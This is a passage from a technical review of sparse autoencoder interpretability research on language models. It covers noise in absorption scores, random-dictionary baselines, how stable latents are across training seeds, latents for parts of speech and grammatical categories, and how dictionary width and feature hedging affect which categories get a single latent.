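With 16 latents, single-feature probing stops distinguishing good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing score's correlation with direction match fell to 0.49, and its correlation with firing F1 fell to −0.22.

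### The noise in absorption scores

Chanin left absorption out of the audit because that test diagnoses one fault and does not rate a dictionary overall. No published study seems to have rescored absorption on a fixed dictionary with new seeds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on different amounts of text and ran SAEBench on each. The absorption rates below are for ReLU dictionaries with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at two strengths of the sparsity penalty.

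| Training tokens | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 25 million | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 50 million | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| 500 million | 0.053 | 0.058 |

The absorption rates of these ReLU dictionaries vary by up to about 0.03 with no steady trend, so part of this variation is probably noise. At an L0 of 40, the gap between Matryoshka (0.05) and BatchTopK (0.49) is more than ten times as large and very unlikely to be noise. But the ReLU dictionaries have an L0 of roughly 900 to 1,400, where there is little absorption to measure, so scores may vary more in sparser dictionaries.

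For a linguist, the variation between letters also matters, because letters stand in for other categories. In the transcoder comparison, a typical spread across the 26 letters was 20 points. If the letters were a random sample of categories, the standard error of a dictionary's mean would be $20/\sqrt{26}$, or about 4 points, and a difference between two dictionaries would have to be about 11 points to count. Two of the three Gemma gaps in that table, both about 8 points, would not count. This calculation ignores that both dictionaries are tested on the same letters, and accounting for that could lower the threshold.

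### Dictionaries with random parts

Even a difference well above the noise needs a sensible baseline. Korznikov's team trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three kinds with a random component:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions stay near their random starting values, as in the restricted dictionaries discussed earlier.
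- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives one-latent probing accuracy at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. It shows the better result where the team tried two ways of drawing the random vectors.

| Model and layer | Design | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
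| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.652 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.768 | 0.682 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries, and that current tests therefore can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. "Match" is too strong for probing, where the trained dictionary has the higher average in all 30 comparisons and the difference is statistically significant in 21. Against the best baseline in each row, the difference is significant only once, for JumpReLU at layer 19. But with three seeds and standard deviations near 0.03, the comparison could easily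 miss a real gap of 0.04.

The frozen decoder is also weaker evidence against probing than it looks, because probing never uses the decoder and this baseline's encoder trains normally. When Chanin shuffled a trained dictionary's decoder directions among its latents, probing accuracy with $k = 5$ went from 0.858 to 0.857.

The frozen encoder is a fairer test because its latents respond to random patterns. Korznikov's team suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will track any category by chance. But at layer 12, the frozen-encoder dictionaries score 0.638 and 0.652, about the same as the 0.65 that SAEBench reports for raw coordinates. Using 32 times as many random directions as the model has coordinates evidently brought little or no gain.

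Chanin made the whole dictionary random and set a threshold to give it the same L0 as the trained one. On a reduced set of probing tasks with $k = 5$, the random dictionary scored 0.744 and the trained one scored 0.858. Training clearly helps, but an untrained dictionary can still score in the low 0.70s.

Korznikov's group describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. A score for a grammatical category should be compared with the score of a random dictionary of equal width and L0 on the same test. If the best latent for plurals has an F1 of 0.80 and the best random latent reaches 0.75, training has contributed very little. SAEBench's document-level tasks can't supply this baseline, because the chance of a lucky match may be quite different for single words.

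A clear description of a latent is even weaker evidence. When language models wrote and tested the descriptions, soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE and found latents about as interpretable as those from a trained model. One likely reason is that a random transformer's activations still preserve the identity of the input token, so a latent can fire selectively on one word even if the model has learned no grammar.

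### Whether a latent comes back after retraining

A plural latent that passes all these tests might still exist only because of one set of random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed.

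Latents from two dictionaries were paired one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, first between encoder rows and then between decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. Across all nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two runs of a 131,000-latent dictionary on Llama 3 8B shared just 30%. ReLU and gated dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones.

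One linguistic example is a latent for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", which had a nearly identical match in the second run, with a similarity of 0.97. Another latent fired on definite articles and other common words in legal language. Its description predicted its firing very well, but its closest match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often grammatical latents reappear between runs.

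The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection started from the same random seed, so agreement between these dictionaries is no substitute for retraining with different seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared | ReLU latents shared |
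|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures may overstate how reliably latents would reappear with a new seed. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, both latents have the same index number, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

Ghosh's team describe probing accuracy as broadly consistent across token budgets. Between 5 million and 500 million tokens, it rose from 0.756 to 0.805 for one of the two ReLU settings in the absorption table and from 0.791 to 0.808 for the other. The first rise is above Chanin's threshold, so more data may help somewhat. But two dictionaries can score nearly the same while sharing few latents, so a stable benchmark score is no evidence that any particular latent is stable.

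Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often a decoder direction similar to each latent's reappears in other runs. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure and Paulo and Belrose's aren't directly comparable, because this study used smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule that ignores the encoder.

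Stable latents responded to phrases, syntactic roles and constructions more often than unstable ones did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Deleting the stable latents also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. This is encouraging for grammatical categories, although the study does not report separate figures for tense or number.

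Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents together span much the same part of the activation space in every run. This suggests that each run divides the same region differently, so a category in that region would survive retraining as a group of latents but not as a single latent. However, the region's effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions occupy, is about 60% of the total, so agreement between runs on such a large region is weak evidence about any one category.

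*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should give more weight to consistency between runs. To test a claim about the plural, a researcher could retrain the dictionary several times, find the best plural latent in each run and count the runs in which it reaches a set F1. Searching by F1 is better than matching latents by direction, because a different latent that detects plurals equally well should also count. A few runs are weak evidence, since a design that produces a good plural latent in only 55% of runs will still do so five times in a row about one time in twenty.

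## Evidence from parts of speech and other grammatical categories

Several groups have searched trained dictionaries directly for grammatical categories, mostly using text already annotated for grammar. Nearly all of them studied a single dictionary, either an existing one or one they trained. Their results show how well a particular SAE separates nouns from verbs or past tense from present, but they can't be used to rank the designs because each study uses its own model, layer and measure.

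### Seventeen parts of speech in one dictionary

Bondielli and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on the GUM treebank, which contains about 252,000 English words and punctuation marks from many genres, each labeled with one of 17 part-of-speech tags. They encoded the activations at layer 30, close to the model's output, with a public TopK dictionary of 131,072 latents. When the tokenizer split a word, they used its first piece.

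For each tag, they trained a logistic regression to tell words with that tag from all other words, with an L1 penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. They then ranked the latents by positive weight, so the top of the noun list holds the latents whose firing counts most in favour of "noun". The *coverage* of the first $k$ latents on the list for tag $c$ is

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{at least one of the first } k \text{ latents fires on } t\big],$$

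where $T_c$ is the set of words with that tag. If one latent fires on 60 of 100 nouns and a second fires on 30, 10 of which the first already covers, the coverage for $k = 2$ is 0.80. A tag's group is the shortest stretch from the top of its list that reaches a coverage of 0.95.

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. The table gives the group size and two other measures for eleven tags.

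| Tag | Latents in group | Distinctiveness | F1 in tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| determiner | 11 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| adposition (mostly prepositions) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| pronoun | 20 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| auxiliary verb | 28 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| noun | 34 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| interjection | 38 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| verb | 52 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| proper noun | 60 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
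| adverb | 72 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| adjective | 81 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rarely gain new words. Every closed class needs fewer latents than any open class, though auxiliaries need almost as many as nouns.

*Distinctiveness* compares the groups on held-out text. If $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of words with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ fires, then

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}} .$$

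If all 17 groups fired on every word, $D$ would be 1/17, or about 0.06, which the paper treats as chance. The mean over the tags is 0.27. For nouns, $M_{c,c}$ is 0.949 and $D$ is 0.336, so the sum is about 2.8, which means an average noun activates its own group and nearly two others. An interjection activates about ten groups in all.

By the formula, a distinctiveness of 1 means that no other group fires on words with the group's tag. The paper says it would mean that the group fires only on its own tag, but a noun group that also fired on every verb could still score 1.

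A test on short template sentences such as "I see the dog" measures these false positives more directly. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision only 0.19, so about five groups fired on each word and one of them was right. Some false positives came from latents that respond to the first token of any text. Another cause is probably the coverage rule, which rewards a group for firing on its tag but does not penalize it for firing elsewhere. The logistic regression can cancel one latent's false positives with a negative weight on another, but the groups keep only latents with positive weights.

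The 498 latents tag text well when a new classifier combines them using its own weights. The table compares probes on three kinds of input. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

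The SAE row appears to use only the 498 latents, since Bondielli's team say it has about an eighth as many inputs as the others. The choice of latents affects accuracy, which fell to about 0.69 when they replaced half of the latents with random ones and to 0.24 when they replaced them all.

Although the latents come from near the end of the model, they tag words no better than the embeddings do. An embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before any layer processes it, so it is the same in every sentence.

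Bondielli and colleagues argue that word identity plays only a minor role, because a probe trained on randomly assigned tags, one for each word form, reached an accuracy of only 0.54. This result rules out pure memorisation, but real tags are easier to learn than random ones because words with the same tag tend to have similar embeddings. The latents could still be responding to words that are usually nouns, whether or not they are nouns in the sentence. Pairs like "to drink" and "the drink" would test this, and the paper reports that its verb and noun groups overlap on such pairs.

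### Spread over many latents, or one latent per word?

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that groups of latents represent parts of speech, but they favour a simpler explanation for the differences in group size, namely that a class with few word forms needs few latents because one latent per form is enough. The four latents for coordinating conjunctions could correspond to "and", "or", "but" and one rarer word. In the template sentences, the determiner group's activity varied only where the templates allowed something other than "the".

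This explanation works for the closed classes but can't fully account for nouns. No 34 words make up 95% of the nouns in ordinary English, so if 34 latents cover 95% of nouns, some of them must respond to many different nouns. Those latents could still track meaning rather than grammar, since latents for people, places, periods of time and so on could together cover most nouns.

Group sizes also change with depth. From layer 2 to layer 30, the number of latents needed fell from 71 to 16 for adpositions and rose from 12 to 34 for nouns. Each layer has its own dictionary, so part of this change may be due to chance variation in training, but the number of word forms can't explain it because the words are the same at both layers.

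We also can't tell from group size whether the dictionary has a clean single latent. Suppose one latent fires on 90% of nouns, and 33 others, each for a particular word it misses, bring the coverage to 95%. Feature absorption would produce this pattern. The group has 34 latents, but a dictionary with no usable noun latent would also have a group of 34 if each latent covered a different 2.8% of nouns.

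Determiners, coordinating conjunctions, pronouns and verbs each have one latent with by far the largest regression weight, while no latent stands out for adjectives, adverbs or proper nouns. These weights only hint at how well a single latent identifies a category, because the size of a weight also depends on how strongly the latent fires, and the paper gives no precision or recall for individual latents.

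### Tense, number and gender across languages

A latent that fires on plurals in English, Turkish and Arabic can't be detecting only English word forms. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such latents in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained a gated SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 16 of each model, using 250 million tokens of mainly English text. The Llama SAE recovers 93% of the loss for English and 81% for Chinese.

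For each language and grammatical category, they fitted a linear probe to treebank sentences, representing each sentence by the sum of its activations. They then estimated how much each latent affects the probe's output $m$. If a latent has strength $a$ in one sentence and $a'$ in a contrasting one, its effect is roughly

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a),$$

the slope of the output times the change in strength. The version they used averages the slope over ten steps between the two sentences, which makes it more accurate.

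A few latents accounted for most of the effect. Brinkmann's team kept the top 32 for each language and category, then measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of latents in both lists by the number of distinct latents across the two. This overlap reached about 50%, or about 21 shared latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

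Different categories shared fewer latents, 14% on average, so the overlap doesn't come only from latents that influence every probe. Singular and masculine shared 41%, which makes sense because many adjectives and pronouns mark both.

Removing all latents that were influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy on Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered accuracy to 64%. The probes therefore depend heavily on a small set of shared latents, which is good evidence that the dictionary contains grammatical information more general than word forms.

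Brinkmann and colleagues provide weaker evidence that single latents cleanly match grammatical categories, because they summed each latent's activations over a sentence, which doesn't show which words the latent fired on. SAEBench's averages over texts have the same limitation. Brinkmann and colleagues also inspected some latents by hand and found ones that fire on plural nouns or on past-tense verbs in several languages, but they didn't measure precision or recall.

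They also changed one hand-picked latent at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted category (tense, number or gender) in the translation and rarely affected the other two. For some categories, one latent was not enough. They had to tune the latent's strength for each category and language, often setting it far above its natural range, and some outputs degenerated. A latent that can push the model towards the past tense under these conditions does not necessarily fire on every past-tense verb.

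### Sentence pairs that differ in one feature

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a tighter control in *LinguaLens*. They wrote 50 sentences for each of 99 English and 46 Chinese linguistic features, from the past tense to politeness. They then edited every sentence to remove the feature while changing the meaning as little as possible, for instance by replacing "is eaten" with "eats". A latent that tracks the topic should respond equally to both versions.

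Their dictionaries cover all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The main text doesn't give their width or activation function, but latents are numbered as high as 75,327, so each dictionary has more than 75,000 latents.

Jing's team scored each latent with two conditional probabilities. *Sufficiency* is the probability that it fires on the original sentence, given that it is silent on the edited one. *Necessity* is the probability that it is silent on the edited sentence, given that it fires on the original. Here a latent "fires" if its strength is at least its median over the corpus. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

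$$\frac{2n_{\text{orig}}}{2n_{\text{orig}} + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{neither}}} ,$$

where $n_{\text{orig}}$ counts the pairs in which the latent fires only on the original, and the other two terms count pairs in which it fires on both sentences or on neither. With 30 pairs of the first kind and 10 of each of the others, the score is 0.75.

The formula leaves out pairs in which the latent fires only on the edited sentence. So a latent that fired only on the edited sentence in 47 of 50 pairs, and was right on the other three, would score a perfect 1. The team had GPT-4o check the ten best latents for each feature, which should catch cases this extreme.

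The selected latents averaged 0.75 for English morphology, which includes tense and plural endings, and 0.82 for English syntax. These averages are probably too high, because the team scored the latents on the same 50 pairs they had used to select them from tens of thousands of latents. Some edits also change more than one thing. The example for plural nouns turns "I like these books" into "I like these book", so a latent that responds to correct grammar might be mistaken for one that responds to plurals.

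Jing and colleagues also changed latents while the model was writing, but the results for the past tense were weak. Setting a past-tense latent at layer 8 to a strength of 10 made the past tense more prominent in six of 50 trials (12%), compared with two (4%) for random latents. Setting it to zero made the past tense less prominent in 24 trials (48%), compared with 22 (44%). These differences are too small to support the paper's description of all the tested features as having clear causal effects. The result for the linking-verb latent was stronger. Strengthening it made linking verbs more prominent in 52% of trials, compared with 24% for random latents.

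English and Chinese shared fewer latents for morphology and syntax than for meaning and conversational functions such as politeness. This seems to conflict with Brinkmann and colleagues' results, but Chinese doesn't inflect verbs for tense and rarely marks plurals, so the two languages have less morphology to share.

### Categories too common to be sparse

In the training portion of GUM, nouns make up 17% of the tokens and verbs 11%. A latent that cleanly matched either category would have to fire far more often than most latents do. SAE researchers have often suspected that such frequent latents are artefacts, and some have proposed penalties to remove them.

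Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are real features. In one experiment, they removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations at layer 25 and trained new TopK dictionaries on what was left. These dictionaries had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as usual. Dense latents thus seem to come from the model and not from SAE training.

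To look for dense latents that track parts of speech, the team used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries, one per layer and apparently with about 16,000 latents each. They recorded which dense latents fired on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of tagged American English. Single categories such as "verb" were poor predictors of when these latents fired. A broader category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted it better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers.

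An AUC of 0.8 is a modest result. Both the category and the firing are yes-or-no variables here, so the AUC reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{category} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{not category} \mid \text{silent})\big].$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 tokens are meaningful words, and a latent fires on 280 of them and on 20 of the other tokens. Its AUC is $(0.93 + 0.69)/2 = 0.81$, although it misses 44% of the meaningful words.

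These dictionaries therefore have frequent latents that roughly separate content words from function words, but the study found no good dense latent for verbs alone. Absorption may be the reason, since a general verb latent would add an active latent on about one token in nine. A penalty on dense latents would make such a latent even less likely.

### Named entities

There is even less direct evidence on named entities. In Bondielli and colleagues' study, proper nouns needed 60 latents, more than any other noun or verb class, and no single latent stood out. A classifier on all 498 latents identified proper nouns with a precision and recall of 0.83, and the proper-noun and noun groups often fired together. The proper-noun group grew from 22 latents at layer 2 to 60 at layer 30.

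Sun and colleagues show a latent at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that fires selectively on proper nouns in an example text, but give no score for it. Another latent, at layer 2, fires on both proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

The proper-noun tag is also an imperfect substitute for named-entity labels. It doesn't distinguish people from places or companies, and it applies to single words, so it leaves out the "of" in "Bank of England".

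The closest test with real entity labels predates SAEs on language models. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016) turned fixed word vectors into sparse codes over 1,024 directions and used them to find names in English, Spanish and Dutch text. It compared several levels of sparsity on the same labels but scored a tagger that could combine all the directions, so the results don't show whether any one direction marked person names.

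### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes the design or the width while keeping the model, the layer and the grammatical labels the same, so they cannot show which design is best for grammar.

| Study | Model and layer | Design | Width | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondielli and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, mainly layer 30 | TopK | 131,072 | 17 parts of speech |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, layer 16 | gated | 32,768 | tense, number, gender, case and others |
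| Jing and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | not stated in main text | over 75,000 | 145 linguistic features |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, all layers | JumpReLU | about 16,000 | merged parts of speech |

The first two rows share a language model but differ in layer, design, width and measure. Any of these differences could explain why Brinkmann's dictionary appears to have more general latents than Bondielli's.

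*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) compares a JumpReLU and a Matryoshka dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka latents were better than the JumpReLU latents at predicting brain activity in eight people listening to 200 sentences. However, the main analyses use brain responses as the target, not grammatical labels. The Matryoshka dictionary is also about twice as wide (32,000 latents against 16,400), so the effect of the design can't be separated from that of the width.

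The Matryoshka latents that best predicted brain activity came mostly from the first 128, and one of these responds to possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their". The earliest part of a nested dictionary can therefore include a latent for a grammatical category, although most of the other early latents that the team describes respond to content, such as people, scenery and emotions.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) also used two designs, TopK and JumpReLU, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, but on different models and to identify languages. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a design based on a distinction between information that stays constant through a text, such as its meaning, and information that belongs to one token, such as grammatical gender. This makes the design a natural candidate for a grammatical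 comparison.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, describes no such comparison in its discussion of linguistic analysis. It recommends matching average sparsity and training data when comparing designs. SAEBench's public dictionaries already nearly match on both, so a first comparison would need only a tagged treebank and token-level precision and recall for each latent.

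## How dictionary width changes which categories get a single latent

None of the grammatical studies tested the effect of dictionary width. Adding latents gives rare categories latents of their own, splits broad categories into narrower ones, and makes general latents lose more instances to absorption. Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, *feature hedging*, in which one latent mixes correlated features because the dictionary has too few latents to represent them separately.

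### What the extra latents represent

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared widths by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, a method they call stitching. If an added latent lowers the narrower dictionary's reconstruction error, it provides information that dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented that content, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

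Eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small range in width from 768 to 98,304 latents. Stitching every combination of latents would take too much computation, so a latent instead counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower dictionary.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its closest counterparts is only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. Bussmann and colleagues summarise the result of doubling the width as one third novel latents and two thirds sparser versions of latents in the narrower dictionary.

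The share of novel latents is probably too high as an estimate of what width adds. Two dictionaries of the same width can have fewer than half of their latents in common if they start from different random weights, so some latents would look novel even without a change in width.

More frequent categories should generally get their own latent first. If a category occurs on a share $f$ of tokens, and its own latent lowers the squared error on those tokens by $g$, the average error would fall by $f \times g$. If "children" makes up 300 tokens in a million and "Ljubljana" makes up 10, a latent for "Ljubljana" would have to reduce the error 30 times as much per token to lower the average error equally.

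In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton and colleagues, a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked, according to Leask and colleagues. This is an early example of rare concepts getting latents as width increases. The synthetic tests by Korznikov's team also fit the argument that more frequent concepts are more likely to get latents, since almost all the features their dictionaries recovered were among the most common.

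### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts with a dictionary that has a single latent. The orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ represent "noun" and "plural". Suppose 30% of tokens are singular nouns with activation $\mathbf{n}$, 10% are plural nouns with activation $\mathbf{n} + \mathbf{p}$, and the rest have zero activation. Ideally, the latent would have direction $\mathbf{n}$.

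Now tilt it towards the plural by an angle $\theta$, so that its direction is $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{n} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{p}$. If the latent's strength is its dot product with the activation, the average squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

The slope at $\theta = 0$ is negative, so the pure noun direction is not the best one. The minimum is where $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, which gives $\theta \approx 17$ degrees.

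| Token | Share of tokens | Error, pure noun latent | Error, tilted latent | Strength of tilted latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular noun | 30% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| plural noun | 10% | 1 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| average over all tokens | | 0.10 | 0.07 | |

The tilt cuts the average error by 30%, but the latent now adds part of the plural direction to the reconstruction of every singular noun. It would also fire at a strength of 0.29 on a word like "they", which is plural but not a noun. A noun latent tilted in much the same way in the earlier example where L0 was too low. That dictionary had a plural latent but could not use both latents on one token, whereas this one has no plural latent.

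Trained dictionaries behave much as the formula predicts. In one of the paper's toy models, the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific feature accompanies it a fifth of the time. For these frequencies, the formula gives a specific component 0.24 times as large as the general one. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty did not correct the tilt, because the specific feature never occurs alone, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

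Hedging can also occur when neither category contains the other. When two features were correlated, the latent mixed them unless the L1 penalty was strong enough. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the missing feature. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant offset included a fraction of the missing feature equal to that feature's frequency.

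Adding a second latent eliminated hedging for features that were only correlated. For a general feature and its subcategory, however, a second latent leads to absorption. Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to each trained dictionary and continuing training. They also trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over some of their content, and the old decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The score is the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions. Absorption should not affect the score, because it changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

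On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the score fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but it did not reach zero for any dictionary. The method may account for part of the decline. Adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest dictionary by half but the widest by only 0.1%, so most of the original latents in the widest dictionary have no closely related new latent.

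An experiment on one dictionary supports the explanation. A single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 latents came to represent CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this content was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

### One text at three widths

An invented example shows how these effects combine. A text of a million tokens contains 100,000 determiners such as "the" and "this", 40,000 plural nouns and 10 mentions of Ljubljana. The table describes the best single latent for each category in three invented dictionaries.

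| Category | Width | What the best latent fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | 1,000 | 95,000 determiners and 20,000 other words that precede nouns | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| determiner | 30,000 | 92,000 determiners and 2,000 other words | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| determiner | 1,000,000 | only "the", 55,000 times | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| plural noun | 1,000 | 36,000 plural nouns and 12,000 words like "they" and "are" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
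| plural noun | 30,000 | 32,000 plural nouns and 2,000 other words | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| plural noun | 1,000,000 | 18,000 plural nouns and 1,000 other words | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Ljubljana | 1,000 | 5,000 place names, including all 10 mentions | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| Ljubljana | 30,000 | 200 names of Central European cities, including all 10 mentions | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Ljubljana | 1,000,000 | 9 of the 10 mentions | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

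In the narrowest dictionary, hedging makes the determiner and plural latents less precise. Each also responds to things that resemble its category or often occur near it. At 30,000 latents, both are more precise, but the plural latent starts to miss frequent words such as "people" that have their own latents. The city still shares a latent with its neighbours.

In the widest dictionary, the city has a clean latent for the first time, but determiners and plural nouns no longer do. A probe on five latents would find nearly all the determiners, because a handful of words make up most of the class. It would recover only the most frequent of the missing plural nouns, which are spread over thousands of words.

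It is probably hard for one dictionary to have a latent for a rare name and also keep the plural in a single latent. "Children" is more common than "Ljubljana", so a latent for it reduces the average error more, unless the city's latent helps far more per token. A dictionary wide enough to have a latent for a rare name will therefore usually have latents for many common plural nouns too, and each of those can absorb the plural feature.

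### Measured trends up to a million latents

Reconstruction improves with width, though by less each time. Leask and colleagues report these figures for GPT-2 small.

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

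Karvonen and colleagues average the scores of each SAEBench design over L0 values between 40 and 200. As dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for all seven designs. Absorption gets worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka.

A sparse autoencoder can have better interpretability scores and still show more absorption, because a narrow latent is often easier to describe than a general one with a few dozen unexplained exceptions.

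The Gemma Scope collection extends the range to a million latents, with JumpReLU dictionaries on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries in this collection also had better reconstruction and interpretability but worse absorption. Chanin and colleagues compared only two widths in the original first-letter study, but they found the same trend in absorption with a stricter metric, so the trend doesn't depend on SAEBench's looser scoring rule.

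One-latent probing shows no such clear trend, and Karvonen and colleagues say its scores barely differ between widths. In their summary of the first release, they add that the effect depends on the layer of Gemma-2-2B. Wider dictionaries scored worse in early layers and had mixed results in later ones. Early layers may keep more information about individual words, which would give a wide dictionary more chances to replace a general latent with latents for specific words, but nobody has tested this explanation.

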